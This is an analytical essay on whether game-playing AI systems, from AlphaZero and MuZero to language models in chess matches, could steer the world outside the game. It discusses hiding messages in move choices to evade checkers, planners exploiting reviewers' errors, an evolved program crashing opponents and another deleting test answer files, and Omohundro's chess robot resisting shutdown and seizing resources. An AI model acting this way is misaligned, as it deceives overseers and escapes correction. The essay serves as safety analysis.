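TurnTrout's review of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) says that Russell explains why our understanding of agency is too crude for us to talk coherently about AlphaGo's "purpose". The book also introduces wireheading, in which a system gets its reward by interfering with the reward signal instead of doing the task. A Go program could hardly do this if it knew only the board. If it came to suspect that there was a wider world, with someone in it who decided its score, could it communicate with that person using only legal moves?

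A Go program could try to write on the board with its stones. The board has 19 lines in each direction, and letters three points wide and five high are just about readable. With a one-point gap between letters, HELLO is exactly 19 points wide. It needs 48 stones, almost two-thirds of the 75 that a player places in a 150-move game. The program would almost certainly lose, and the opponent could spoil the word by playing on one of its points, but anyone looking at the board could read the finished word. A code hidden in the choice between equally good moves would not weaken the program's play, but a person who did not know about it would never notice.

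Legal moves therefore still let the program communicate with people outside the game, though slowly, and in a way that either weakens its play or is hard to decipher. Whether it would do so depends on its objective. If U scores only the current game, spelling HELLO is a poor way to play. If U also covered later games, and the program predicted that the reader would raise its score in thousands of them, losing this one might be worthwhile. Someone checking the 48 moves one by one would find nothing wrong, because each is legal.

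The hard part of the story is the earlier step, in which the program begins to suspect that anyone exists to write to. One commenter under *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that AlphaGo would learn almost nothing about its opponents from their moves. A program that models only the board would never compose a message.

### Language models that play games

Language models already contain information about the world beyond the board, because they are trained on huge amounts of text, including text about chess players and how to annoy them. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes how new it was for such a model to play good chess. Until then, programmers had to explicitly encode the 8×8 board, how each piece moved and the goal of the game, then train a machine learning model by having it play against itself. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general model from OpenAI,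 played without having been built for the game.

A language model has no list of legal moves from which its output must come. It produces text, and the text may contain an illegal move or no move at all. If only legal moves are to reach the board, another program has to enforce this, as in the example where an illegal move brings everything to a halt. This gives us four combinations:

| | Little besides the move gets out | Much else can get out |
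|---|---|---|
| **The search lists only legal moves** | Stockfish on a locked-down computer | Stockfish on an ordinary desktop |
| **The system can write anything** | A language model whose text is discarded except for the move | A language model that also talks to its opponent |

On Kaggle Game Arena, which opened in 2025, language models play games against each other. Models from companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete in livestreamed matches, according to Kaggle's description, quoted in the forum thread *Chess Discussions*. Each match runs inside a game environment and a harness, the code that connects the model to the game. A chess harness shows the model the position, extracts the move from the model's reply and passes it to the board.

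How the harness handles illegal moves affects where the restriction lies. Listing the legal moves in the prompt makes illegal ones less likely, but the model can still write them. If the harness rejects illegal moves, it keeps them out of the game without changing what the model can write. If it also lets the model try again, the rejected attempts give the model information about what the harness will accept. If a broadcast shows the model's reasoning as well as its moves, everything the model writes still reaches an audience.

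Matches like these show that a system with a very broad world model can play chess through a narrow channel, but they are weak evidence about why it stays inside the game. A model that wanted to bully its opponent would have no obvious way to do so, so the absence of bullying means little. Illegal moves are weak evidence too, because a model that has lost track of the pieces will make them without intending to cheat. A legal move meant to unsettle the opponent is hard to recognise, since language models also make many ordinary mistakes. The opponent in these matches is also a model and may see only the position.

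Researchers could learn more by adapting the earlier test, in which a machine replaces the person, and changing only the description of the opponent given to the model. If the model chose sharper moves against a nervous person than against a machine of the same strength, it might be using the person's nerves to win. The sharper moves could also come from a prediction that nervous people misplay certain positions, so the researchers would need to match the two opponents' chess weaknesses as well as their ratings.

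The YouTube channel GothamChess has run a tournament in which chatbots exchange comments as well as moves. Massaro's *LLMs Can't Teach You Shit* describes how the organiser gives each chatbot the position and the other chatbot's last message. The chatbots often explain the position alongside their moves, and usually get it wrong. These comments could affect how the opponent plays. For example, a false claim to have a forced win might persuade it to play too cautiously. But chatbots explain things all the time, so a wrong explanation is not necessarily a trick. To test whether the comments harmed the opponent's play, we could replace them with neutral ones and see whether it played better. To test whether a chatbot made them for that purpose, we could tell it that its opponent would never see them and check whether it still made them.

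Meta designed Cicero, which it presented in 2022, to write free text as well as choose moves. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before they all reveal their moves at once. It planned its moves and wrote messages to the human players to further those plans. Its messages could raise its score by changing what those players believed, and anyone who plays Diplomacy well must influence beliefs in this way.

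That makes Cicero a poor test of steering outside the game, because persuading people is part of Diplomacy. It is better evidence that a game's boundary may not keep a program away from people. An offer to support an attack on Vienna is normal play in Diplomacy, while an offer to pay another player fifty dollars is not, yet both are short English messages that can be sent through the same channel. A simple program can check whether a chess move is legal, but telling these two offers apart requires understanding what they mean.

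### Checking outputs one by one outside games

Nobody can check in advance every possible output of a system that writes ordinary text. Even if the system could use only the 1,000 most common English words and had to answer in exactly 100 words, it would have 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible answers. Most would be gibberish, but the rest would still be far too many to read.

The MIRI employee concedes that we might check outputs in groups. This works well when one rule covers the whole group. If a heating system can safely set a building's temperature to 18 or 22 degrees, every setting in between is probably safe too. But the rule covers only single outputs, so a controller that jumped between 18 and 22 every minute might wear out the boiler without ever choosing a forbidden temperature. A limit on how often the setting can change would prevent this, but someone would have to think of adding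 it.

A reviewer could instead check only the answer the system finally produces. This avoids having to check impossibly many candidates, and it is how people normally deal with advice. But the reviewer then has to foresee what the answer will lead to. This is easy for a chess move, but even an expert may be unable to tell from the design of a new drug what it would do in the body. The answer can also affect the reviewer, who has to read it before rejecting it. A planner with a broad world model and a physical objective that depended on approval could choose its answer partly for that effect.

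Mistakes in checking matter more when the system chooses its outputs by search. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful answer in a million. This might be an acceptable risk if the answers came at random. But a planner that scored higher when a harmful answer was approved would search for the answers the reviewer misjudged. How often it found one would depend on how well it could predict the reviewer, so the average error rate would be a poor guide.

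Mathematical proofs are a more promising case. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, however long it is, so we do not need to trust the system that wrote it. The MIRI employee guesses that most theorem provers are safe even under strong optimization, but stresses that the details of the design matter a lot. The check shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not why the system chose this proof from the many that would have passed. That choice can carry a message, just as a choice between equally good chess moves can. If people need to know only whether the theorem is true, the computer can withhold the proof and report only that it is valid, which removes this way of sending a message.

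In most other work, people need the details. A city that asks for a plan to repair its bridges needs the plan itself, which is useful because it will change what engineers, suppliers and drivers do. A checker cannot approve the plan for having no effects outside a game, and must instead decide which effects are acceptable, usually without a complete set of rules.

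## A world model that contains only the board

A Go program has no reason to spell HELLO with its stones unless its world model contains somebody who might read it. Neither AlphaZero's model nor Stockfish's contains any people. Many people who argue about AI risk think this is the main reason engines stay within the game. This explains an engine's plans well, but training can also reward effects that the model doesn't represent.

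### What AlphaZero and MuZero model

AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 8×8 grids. Twelve grids show where the pieces of each type stand, and two show whether the position has occurred before. The program supplies these 14 grids for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. Silver and colleagues list the other seven grids, which cover the player's colour, the number of moves so far, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The stack does not include the opponent's name, the match score or the time on the clock.

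The rules of chess complete the engine's world model because they determine exactly what position follows each move. The model does not cover even other board games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and Plaat points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

MuZero has to learn its own substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions:

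- **Representation:** s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns the positions observed so far into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- **Dynamics:** (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction:** (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

The search applies h once and then g again and again, so it never needs to construct a future board. Training runs the model five moves ahead along recorded games and adjusts all three functions together to reduce

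Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖².

MuZero's training loss requires only that the hidden state support good predictions of the reward, the value and the policy, so the state need not resemble a chessboard. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

The two programs also treat illegal moves differently. AlphaZero removes them at every position in its search tree. MuZero removes them only at the root, where it chooses the move it will play and can get a list of legal moves from the environment. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves but rarely does, because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

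The environment sets MuZero's action space by listing the legal moves at the root of each search. MuZero learns its world model in training, and training also determines which later moves it considers and what it predicts they will lead to. If a programmer removed the list, MuZero would probably still play mostly legal moves, but only because its training games contained no illegal ones.

MuZero's model covers only the board because its training data cover only the board. If a programmer added a camera image of the opponent's face to its observations and trained it on games against people, the model could come to include more. If a frightened face made a win more likely, information about fear would improve the value predictions, so training would tend to put it into the hidden state without anyone having to define fear. Training would tend to leave out the wallpaper behind the opponent,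 since it predicts nothing. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the programmers supply the rules that lead from one position to the next, and those rules don't describe how a face changes.

### Instrumental convergence on the board

In forum discussions, some people say chess programs are harmless because of their ontology, the set of things a system's model treats as existing. On this view, a chess program's ontology contains only pieces, squares and turns, while a dangerous system's would cover the outside world, including people, computers and power stations. They accept that engines show instrumental convergence, but say it is limited to the game.

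Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation function rewarded material, mobility and king safety, among other things. Material and mobility are the chess equivalents of resources and freedom of action. An extra rook helps to attack the king, get a pawn to the last rank or hold a difficult draw, so programmers could give a rook a value without knowing which plan the engine would follow. But the rook is only a means to winning, and the engine will sacrifice it if its search finds that this forces checkmate.

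Material isn't useful for every goal. In losing chess, where a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, an extra rook is a burden. King safety is also a poor parallel to a machine's incentive to stay switched on, because checkmate is itself a loss, whereas being switched off matters to a planner only because it prevents the planner from achieving its goal.

A planner whose model contains only chess positions would have no reason to convert the Earth into computers, even if it had the option, because it can't predict that rock can become computers or that more computers would help it. A sceptic in one of these discussions objected that Bostrom describes a machine that converts the Earth into computing material to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and expected him to predict the same of a chess program, whatever its model contained. But Bostrom's machine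 has to make both predictions to conclude that converting the Earth would help it find a proof.

The sceptic also doubted that the problem would be interesting if it were so easy to solve. It is easy for chess because a program can play superbly with a model of nothing but the game, but a machine that runs a factory needs a model of the factory.

A related argument is that a chess program's inputs and outputs are so limited that no amount of training would obviously make it aware of its own situation, since nothing in the task rewards such awareness. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, but the 119 grids it took as input contained no information about those chips. The person who made this argument contrasted such a program with a system that had learned from all the data humanity has, could write any text, and had been pushed extremely hard never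 to lose at chess. That system might find ways to avoid losing that involved acting on the outside world. Another participant replied that training such a system to play chess well would just produce a language model that was good at chess, unless someone deliberately rewarded threats and other tricks. This participant did not suggest that AlphaZero could have learned about the outside world.

### Ignorant agents and indifferent agents

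One participant thought it was easy to build an agent that was ignorant of or indifferent to everything outside a given ontology, and so would never try to seize more computing power. In the eight-planner example, a planner was ignorant if its world model contained only the board, and indifferent if its objective was formal. Either was enough to prevent steering.

Someone else replied that specifying an ontology may not be much easier than specifying the right objective. Their example was a machine that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe. Diamond is easy to define in terms of atoms, as carbon in which each atom is bonded to four others, but a machine that learns its own physics might not represent the world as atoms. The programmer would have to find out what counts as carbon in the machine's model, and the definition might stop working whenever the machine revised its physics.

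The first participant answered that chess is different because the programmers have written down an imaginary universe. I think this is right for AlphaZero: the rules define what a rook is, and no discovery in physics can change that. It is less clear for MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that its hidden state has no built-in meaning, so a programmer can't simply read it to confirm that it represents only the board. To keep a learned model narrow, the programmer has to control the training data, which is simple with chess positions and much harder with text from the internet.

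The participants also wanted to know whether the same approach could work for a system that improves its own learning methods. The optimist suspected that most insights about learning contain little information about our particular universe, so a program might search for them without a model of people. The optimist conceded some safety problems but thought they could be overcome. One difficulty is that such a program would usually test a new method on a real computer, so a method might score well because of a bug in the test, even if the program's model contained neither the computer nor the bug.

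### Predicting human mistakes

A world model that contains only the board still has to include an opponent. Stockfish chooses its moves against a perfect opponent, and AlphaZero against a copy of itself. Neither opponent plays like a person, but researchers have also built models of how people play, including their mistakes.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, first tested whether ordinary engines could predict human moves, using 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. The strongest versions predicted moves better than the weaker ones for players of almost every level. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, predicted moves better than Stockfish, but its accuracy was about the same at every level, so it wasn't capturing what distinguishes a weak player from a strong one.

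They then built Maia, which uses a network like AlphaZero's but learns from games between people on the chess site Lichess. It does no search, because the aim is to predict the move a person would play. There are nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each predicts best for players near its own band. A separate network predicts whether a player is about to make a serious mistake. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still used Maia as its baseline, and noted that Maia does not explicitly model how people think.

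Maia is not a planner, since it compares no futures. But a programmer could put it into one in place of the perfect opponent. Suppose a solid move gives the engine a 0.60 chance of winning whatever the opponent replies. A second move sets a trap. The one correct reply leaves the engine with a chance of 0.50, and every other reply gives it 0.90. Minimax assumes that the opponent will find the correct reply and chooses the solid move. If a model like Maia predicts that this player will find it only 40 percent of the time, the trap is worth

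0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74,

and the engine sets it.

The engine now exploits a human weakness, but it still steers only the game. The trap works through the opponent's next move, which is part of chess, and would work just as well against a machine that made the same mistakes. The sharp move in the eight-planner example differed because it worked by unsettling the person.

This distinction can be unclear. Maia's input includes earlier moves from the game. If people play worse for a while after a blunder, a network could learn this from the moves alone. A planner using that network might choose to win a pawn partly because rattled players tend to make another mistake soon. Its model would then represent the player's state of mind, though only through the effect on their moves.

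### Leela with a piece missing

Engines already exploit human mistakes when they play at odds, which means starting the game without one of their pieces. An ordinary engine is poorly suited to this because its search assumes strong replies, so it rates nearly every move as losing and has little basis for choosing among them.

Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced a Lichess bot that starts each game without one of its knights. The bot relied on contempt, a setting that generally makes an engine avoid draws against weaker opponents. With ordinary networks, it played worse as more pieces were removed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the networks seemed to treat missing bishops as if they were still there, and neglected the resulting weaknesses in the pawns. The networks received the board as input, but these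 positions were too unlike the ones they had been trained to judge.

The developers then trained a network for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they generated games between the existing knight-odds bot and an engine that imitated strong human play. In an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, the new version won 14 games, drew two and lost two. According to *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress, the bot lost 7–3 to David Navara before the special training and beat Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5 after it. This comparison is rough because the opponents differed.

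People do better with more time. Joel Benjamin advised IBM during Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In January 2025 he beat the knight-odds bot 4.5–3.5 in games where he had an hour plus 30 seconds per move. He won the first two by reaching closed positions, in which the pawns block each other. At faster speeds, even the best players struggle. Hikaru Nakamura, then number two in the world, lost 14–2 at knight odds in May 2025, as The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reported. He later lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook, which surprised him, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In November 2025, 19 strong players took on the bots in slow games, mostly at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concluded that a master with an extra rook can no longer be sure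 of winning.

The most recent published challenge gave people an even larger advantage, with Leela starting without its queen and the opponent without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games against grandmasters and other strong players, with three minutes each plus a second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Leela often steered the game into closed positions in which people could not see how to win without giving material back. When people did win, they needed more than 70 moves on average. The organiser, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute on the clock.

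Leela's play can suggest more insight into its opponents than it has. Late in the Benjamin match, according to VnExpress, it passed up a forced draw for a weaker move, as if it were responding to the need for a win. But the match score is not part of a chess position, and Leela's contempt setting would make it avoid draws whatever the score. The network also does not learn about a particular opponent from one game to the next. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* is a Lichess player's account of beating the bot by trial and error in sharp opening lines.

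Leela's evaluations hold most of what it has learned about human weakness. Its search still follows the rules of chess, but training against a humanlike engine has raised the value it gives to positions where such an opponent tends to make mistakes. An engine can't get tired or frightened, so while beating it may have taught Leela which positions people misjudge, Leela had no opportunity to learn how to wear people down.

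Leela could also become good at exhausting human opponents through the way Kaufman selects versions of it. He chooses the networks, updates the opening book and tunes the settings. If he kept whichever version scored best against people, he might keep one that won by exhausting them, without knowing why it won. Leela's world model would not have to change for this to happen.

### A five-in-a-row program that crashed its opponents

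Something similar apparently happened in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018). The students wrote programs to play a form of noughts and crosses in which a player needs five in a row on an infinitely large board. Most of the programs used search, but one used a neural network that its author had developed by artificial evolution, which makes many variants of a program, keeps the more successful ones and varies them again.

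This network took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move. Its coordinate encoding allowed enormous numbers, so it could choose a square extremely far from the rest of the game. It evolved to play such a move immediately, which won a lot of games. The opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

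On an infinite board, a distant square is as legal as any other, so a referee checking each move against the rules would have allowed it. But an opponent's memory is not part of five-in-a-row. The network only needed to produce large numbers at the start of a game, which it could do without modeling memory or crashes, or even looking ahead.

Such a habit could spread quickly. Suppose one network in a hundred opens with a distant move and wins 80 percent of its games, while the others win 50 percent. If each network leaves descendants in proportion to its wins, the ratio of networks with the habit to those without it grows 1.6-fold each generation. Networks with the habit make up about 53 percent of the population after ten generations and about 99 percent after twenty.

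The story is fairly weak evidence. It is a recollection of a class project, published about twenty years later, and it doesn't include win rates or how many opponents crashed. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. But the mechanism is easy to understand, and a programmer could reproduce it in an afternoon. One case is also enough to refute the claim that a program must model something to benefit from affecting it.

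Other anecdotes in the collection make the story easier to believe. In one, researchers used evolution to repair faulty programs, and a test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. In another, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish between two frequencies. It worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. When he disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because it depended on faint electromagnetic effects between components. Nobody had planned this, and the circuit had no model of electromagnetism.

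### Planned effects and selected effects

A planner chooses the action a that maximizes E( U | a, M ). Training and evolution instead choose the program. If θ stands for the program's parameters and R(θ) for the average result it actually gets, they move roughly towards

θ* = argmax over θ of R(θ).

The first formula includes the world model M, but the second does not. R comes from running the program, so it can depend on anything that influences the recorded result, including an opponent's memory. Training can therefore establish an effect on an outside variable X when some variants of the program affect X differently from others, X changes the recorded result, and training keeps the variants with better results. I will call this a selected effect.

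By the definition used so far, the crash was a side effect of each distant move, because it played no part in the network's choice. But unlike a processor's heat, the crash was necessary for the network to survive selection.

A program can plan with a board-only model and still pick up selected effects. Suppose the program in the eight-planner example learns its evaluation function from thousands of games against a person. Training moves the value of each position towards the average result, so the program will value the position after the quiet move at 0.60 and the position after the sharp move, which sometimes unsettles the person, at 0.65. A search one move deep will then choose the sharp move, because the evaluation reflects the person's reactions even though the model contains no person.

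A planner with a broad model switches to the quiet move once its model shows that a machine has replaced the person, but the program with the trained evaluation will keep playing the sharp move until more training lowers that move's value. Likewise, the five-in-a-row network would have kept playing distant moves against opponents with unlimited memory, and would probably have lost.

Selection is also much less likely than planning to find a trick that takes many steps. The distant move worked on the first try. Suppose instead that a trick needed ten unusual moves in a row, that a random variant had a one in a hundred chance of making each one, and that no move helped without the rest. Evolution would produce the whole sequence about once in 10²⁰ attempts, while a planner with an accurate model might find it without having tried any part of it. An engine whose model contains only the board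 can't plan such a trick, so it is limited to tricks that training can find by accident or build up in small, useful steps.

Whether those tricks are possible depends on how the program's games are scored. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing many games against the old version on real computers. In principle, a change could pass by slowing down the other program, though the developers also read the code. AlphaZero's training left much less room for this. The same program played both sides, and the result came from applying the rules to the final position, so a crash would not have counted as a win.

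## An objective defined over game outcomes

AlphaZero's training program determined the winner by applying the rules to the final position. On a chess website, a win is an entry in a database, which a player can get by giving checkmate or because the opponent's internet connection failed. A planner that understood people and computers could have good reasons to treat a win defined by the rules differently from one defined by a database entry.

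### Two meanings of "win"

In the abstract game, a position is won or lost in much the same way that 91 is divisible by 7. The value follows from the rules, and nothing that happens in the room can change it. A win can also be an event, in which a person or a machine records a result at a particular time and place. A formal objective scores the position and a physical objective scores the event. In most games the two agree, but they can come apart:

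| What happens | Formal score for the engine | Physical score for the engine |
|---|---|---|
| The engine gives checkmate, but the arbiter writes down the wrong result | Win | Loss |
| The opponent is winning, but faints and forfeits | Loss | Win |
| A power cut ends the game while the engine is winning | Win | No win |
| Someone enters an invented game in the database | No effect | Win |

A planner with a physical objective stands to gain from the second and fourth events and to lose from the first and third. If it can foresee these events and affect them, it may do so.

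A physical objective must also specify which games it counts. Suppose a robot plays ten games a day and wins 90 percent of them. Switching it off tonight reduces its expected wins by 3,285 if its objective includes the coming year's games, but by none if it covers only today's. The value of a single position doesn't depend on such a choice, because it includes no future games.

### Omohundro's chess robot

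In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless designed very carefully. He writes that it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources regardless of anyone else's safety. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compared such a robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

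His argument starts from a definition. An intelligent system tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish it. The dangerous behaviour then follows in a few short steps:

- A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen gets a very low score.
- Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a goal about chess gives no weight to the people who would lose them.
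- A better algorithm improves every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to rewrite itself.
- A robot that someone has altered to play checkers as well would play less chess. It would therefore resist the change, as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out.

Every step depends on a physical objective with a long scope. Omohundro's slides for *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) give the robot's goal as winning lots of games against good players, which is a count of events. They describe the modern approach to AI as having a utility function and a model of the world, choosing the action with the highest expected utility, and then updating the model. None of the three restrictions on Stockfish applies to this robot, because it acts in the world, models the world and scores what happens there.

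Omohundro considers how the wording of a chess robot's objective matters. The robot will probably have a register in its memory that holds the number of games it has won. If its objective is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. His remedy is to define the objective by what we want to happen in the world. But the register is a physical object too, so this replaces one physical objective with another. The robot still has a strong reason to stay switched on, even though it no longer has a reason to tamper with the register.

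Omohundro's later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), argues that if your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stay on, because you can't play any chess when you're turned off. The argument is persuasive partly because "play good chess" has two meanings. It can mean bringing about as much good chess as possible, which being turned off would prevent. It can also mean choosing good moves when it is your turn. Stockfish meets this second standard whenever someone asks it for a move, and sitting idle doesn't violate it.

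Stockfish has never tried to break into other computers, though its developers took no special precautions to stop it. *AI prediction case study 5*, a later assessment of Omohundro's argument, describes his example as a superintelligent chess computer. His claim is about sufficiently powerful systems that can predict the effects of their actions and modify themselves, so Stockfish does not refute it. But Stockfish does show that a program can become far stronger at chess than any human without becoming such a system.

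### Broersen's reply

Jan Broersen objected to Omohundro's paper in a 2018 blog post for the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*. He first doubts that programs have goals. He argues that people define the search space, the set of possibilities a program looks through, and write the search algorithm, so the goals belong to those people. But he is willing to talk as if programs had goals, since AI designers find this useful.

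His main objection is that a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space for which its designers defined it. He therefore considers it impossible by definition for a chess program, even one with unlimited computing power, to start looking for ways to win outside the game.

A formal objective does confine an engine to the game. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't assign a value to a power cut or a frightened opponent, so more computing power will only help it find better chess moves. The objective of Omohundro's robot instead assigns a value to every future, based on how much chess the robot wins in it. A future with a power cut gets a low value because the robot wins few games in it.

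Broersen also considers a program whose search space includes tactics from outside chess. He thinks introducing such a program begs the question, but he agrees that it would find the strategies Omohundro describes. If we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, he writes, we should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. The two writers largely agree about what each kind of planner would do, but Omohundro's definition already includes actions in the world, while Broersen has in mind the programs people had built.

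Broersen may concede too much. In the eight-planner example, the planner with wide actions, a broad model and a formal objective still played the quiet move. Similarly, the drone would have no reason to kill its opponent if its objective scored positions against a fixed reference opponent, although it would have no reason to avoid killing either. Killing would help if the objective instead scored the entry on the result sheet, since a dead player forfeits.

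In another respect, the reply is too reassuring. "Search space" covers both the options that a program compares and the outcomes that it predicts, and a designer can widen one without the other. The planner that played the sharp move to unsettle its opponent could choose only legal moves, but its predictions extended beyond the game to the opponent's reaction.

Broersen doubted that anyone could describe a fully general search space, since it would be infinite in many dimensions, including concepts, time and experiences. But a system can act in such a space without searching it systematically. A language model that can run commands on a computer considers only a few possible next steps, any of which may lie outside the task its user had in mind.

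### Many objectives that lead to the same chess

*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that we could not learn what an engine would try to achieve outside chess just by watching it play. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only options are valid chess moves. Once the options include actions in the rest of the world, these functions rank them differently, and only a few still look like trying to win.

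Suppose that no chess move affects any of ten things outside the game, such as whether the opponent is calm and whether the computer stays on. An objective can give each one a positive, negative or zero weight, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The planner will play exactly the same moves whichever combination is added to a score for winning at chess, so watching even a million games wouldn't rule out any combination.

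The post adds that training has no mechanism for picking out the few functions that would try to win in the real world. Any neurons a network used to represent the real world would be unavailable for judging chess moves, so training would select against using them that way. This is a good argument about AlphaZero, which never receives any information about the room. It is weaker for a network with a camera on its opponent, because signs of fear help predict the result. But representing fear would not by itself give the network an objective that scored events in the room.

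The argument also gives little reassurance about a system whose objective we don't know. If good chess is compatible with 59,049 attitudes to the outside world, it is compatible with harmful ones too. We don't have to infer the objectives of Stockfish and AlphaZero from their games, because we know how their programmers built them. The problem is much more serious for a language model, because no line of code defines what it is trying to achieve.

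In the comments, one reader explained that *The Problem* claims a superintelligent system would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board. The post's author answered that developers train all AI in somewhat narrow domains, because no training environment is as complex as the world. The MIRI employee replied that developers might not need such an environment. There is a large market for virtual training environments, and nobody knows how realistic they have to be to produce a given ability.

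The author defines a "goal" as a utility function with a simple description. The author concludes that chess bots don't have one, because "trying to win" predicts their moves but not their failure to use the many other ways of winning. But Stockfish looks for the legal move that leads to the best position under the rules of chess, and that simple description predicts both its strong play and its failure to try anything outside the game. The author allows that a bot's goal might be very different from plain winning, and a formal objective is such a goal.

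### Winning and winning by a lot

Programmers can change much about an objective without changing whether it is formal or physical. Go is a clear example because its margin of victory is counted in points. In May 2017 AlphaGo won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin (DeepMind, *Day 1*, 2017). AlphaGo received 7.5 points as compensation for playing second, so Ke Jie was seven points ahead on the board.

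According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It will give up points whenever this makes victory slightly more certain, so its narrow win did not mean that it had evaluated the game as close. Nobody had seen this trade-off clearly in the match against Lee Sedol, because every game ended in a resignation before anyone counted the points.

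KataGo, an open-source Go program, also cares about the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it the objective

U(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final margin in points, b is the width of the board and c is the weight of the score term. The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part rises with the margin, steeply near x₀ and then more and more slowly. At the start of each search, the program sets x₀ to the margin that its network currently predicts. This encourages it to pick up points in simple, likely ways, without gambling on an improbable landslide. In KataGo's main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that.

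To see the difference, suppose a program can choose between a certain win by half a point and a riskier plan that wins by 19 points 95 percent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. With b = 19, c = 0.4 and x₀ = 0, the scores are:

| Option | Score for winning only | Score with KataGo's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Certain win by half a point | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 95% chance of winning by 19 points | 0.90 | 1.09 |

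A program that counts only wins chooses the half-point win, while one that uses KataGo's formula chooses the riskier plan as long as that plan has at least about a 91 percent chance of winning.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap. When a program that ignores the margin is well ahead, its moves are poor examples to learn from because they may throw points away. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes a program with an adjustable setting, λ. The program only tries to win when λ is zero, but also tries to win by a lot when λ is higher. Its developers tested it on a 7×7 board, which was too small to show whether it would beat weak opponents by more, but changing λ affected its choice of moves as expected.

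An objective that ignores points can also produce strange play in a losing position. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match with Lee Sedol. According to Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking*, once AlphaGo could no longer find a clear way to win, it began to make threats that Lee could easily refute. These moves lost points or wasted later opportunities. A person who cared about the margin would have tried to keep the loss small, but AlphaGo's objective did not reward a smaller loss.

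The half-point win and the useless threats both followed from AlphaGo's objective, and KataGo's formula would probably have discouraged both. But neither objective rewards anything outside the game, since the winner and the margin are both facts about the final position. KataGo may beat a beginner by 80 points where AlphaGo would have won by five, and the beginner may feel worse as a side effect.

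A programmer could also define either objective over the physical world, by scoring the result or the margin shown on the tournament's website. A planner that understood websites would then have a reason to change the display. The danger would be about the same whether the objective rewarded displaying a win or a win by 80 points.

### When a formal score rewards more computing power

Even a formal objective can lead a machine to act on the physical world. The Riemann hypothesis is true or false whatever anyone does, but Bostrom's machine converts matter into computers in order to settle it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces the idea, which is older than Bostrom's book, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that such a machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a version in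 which the machine uses up the whole solar system and humanity dies in the process.

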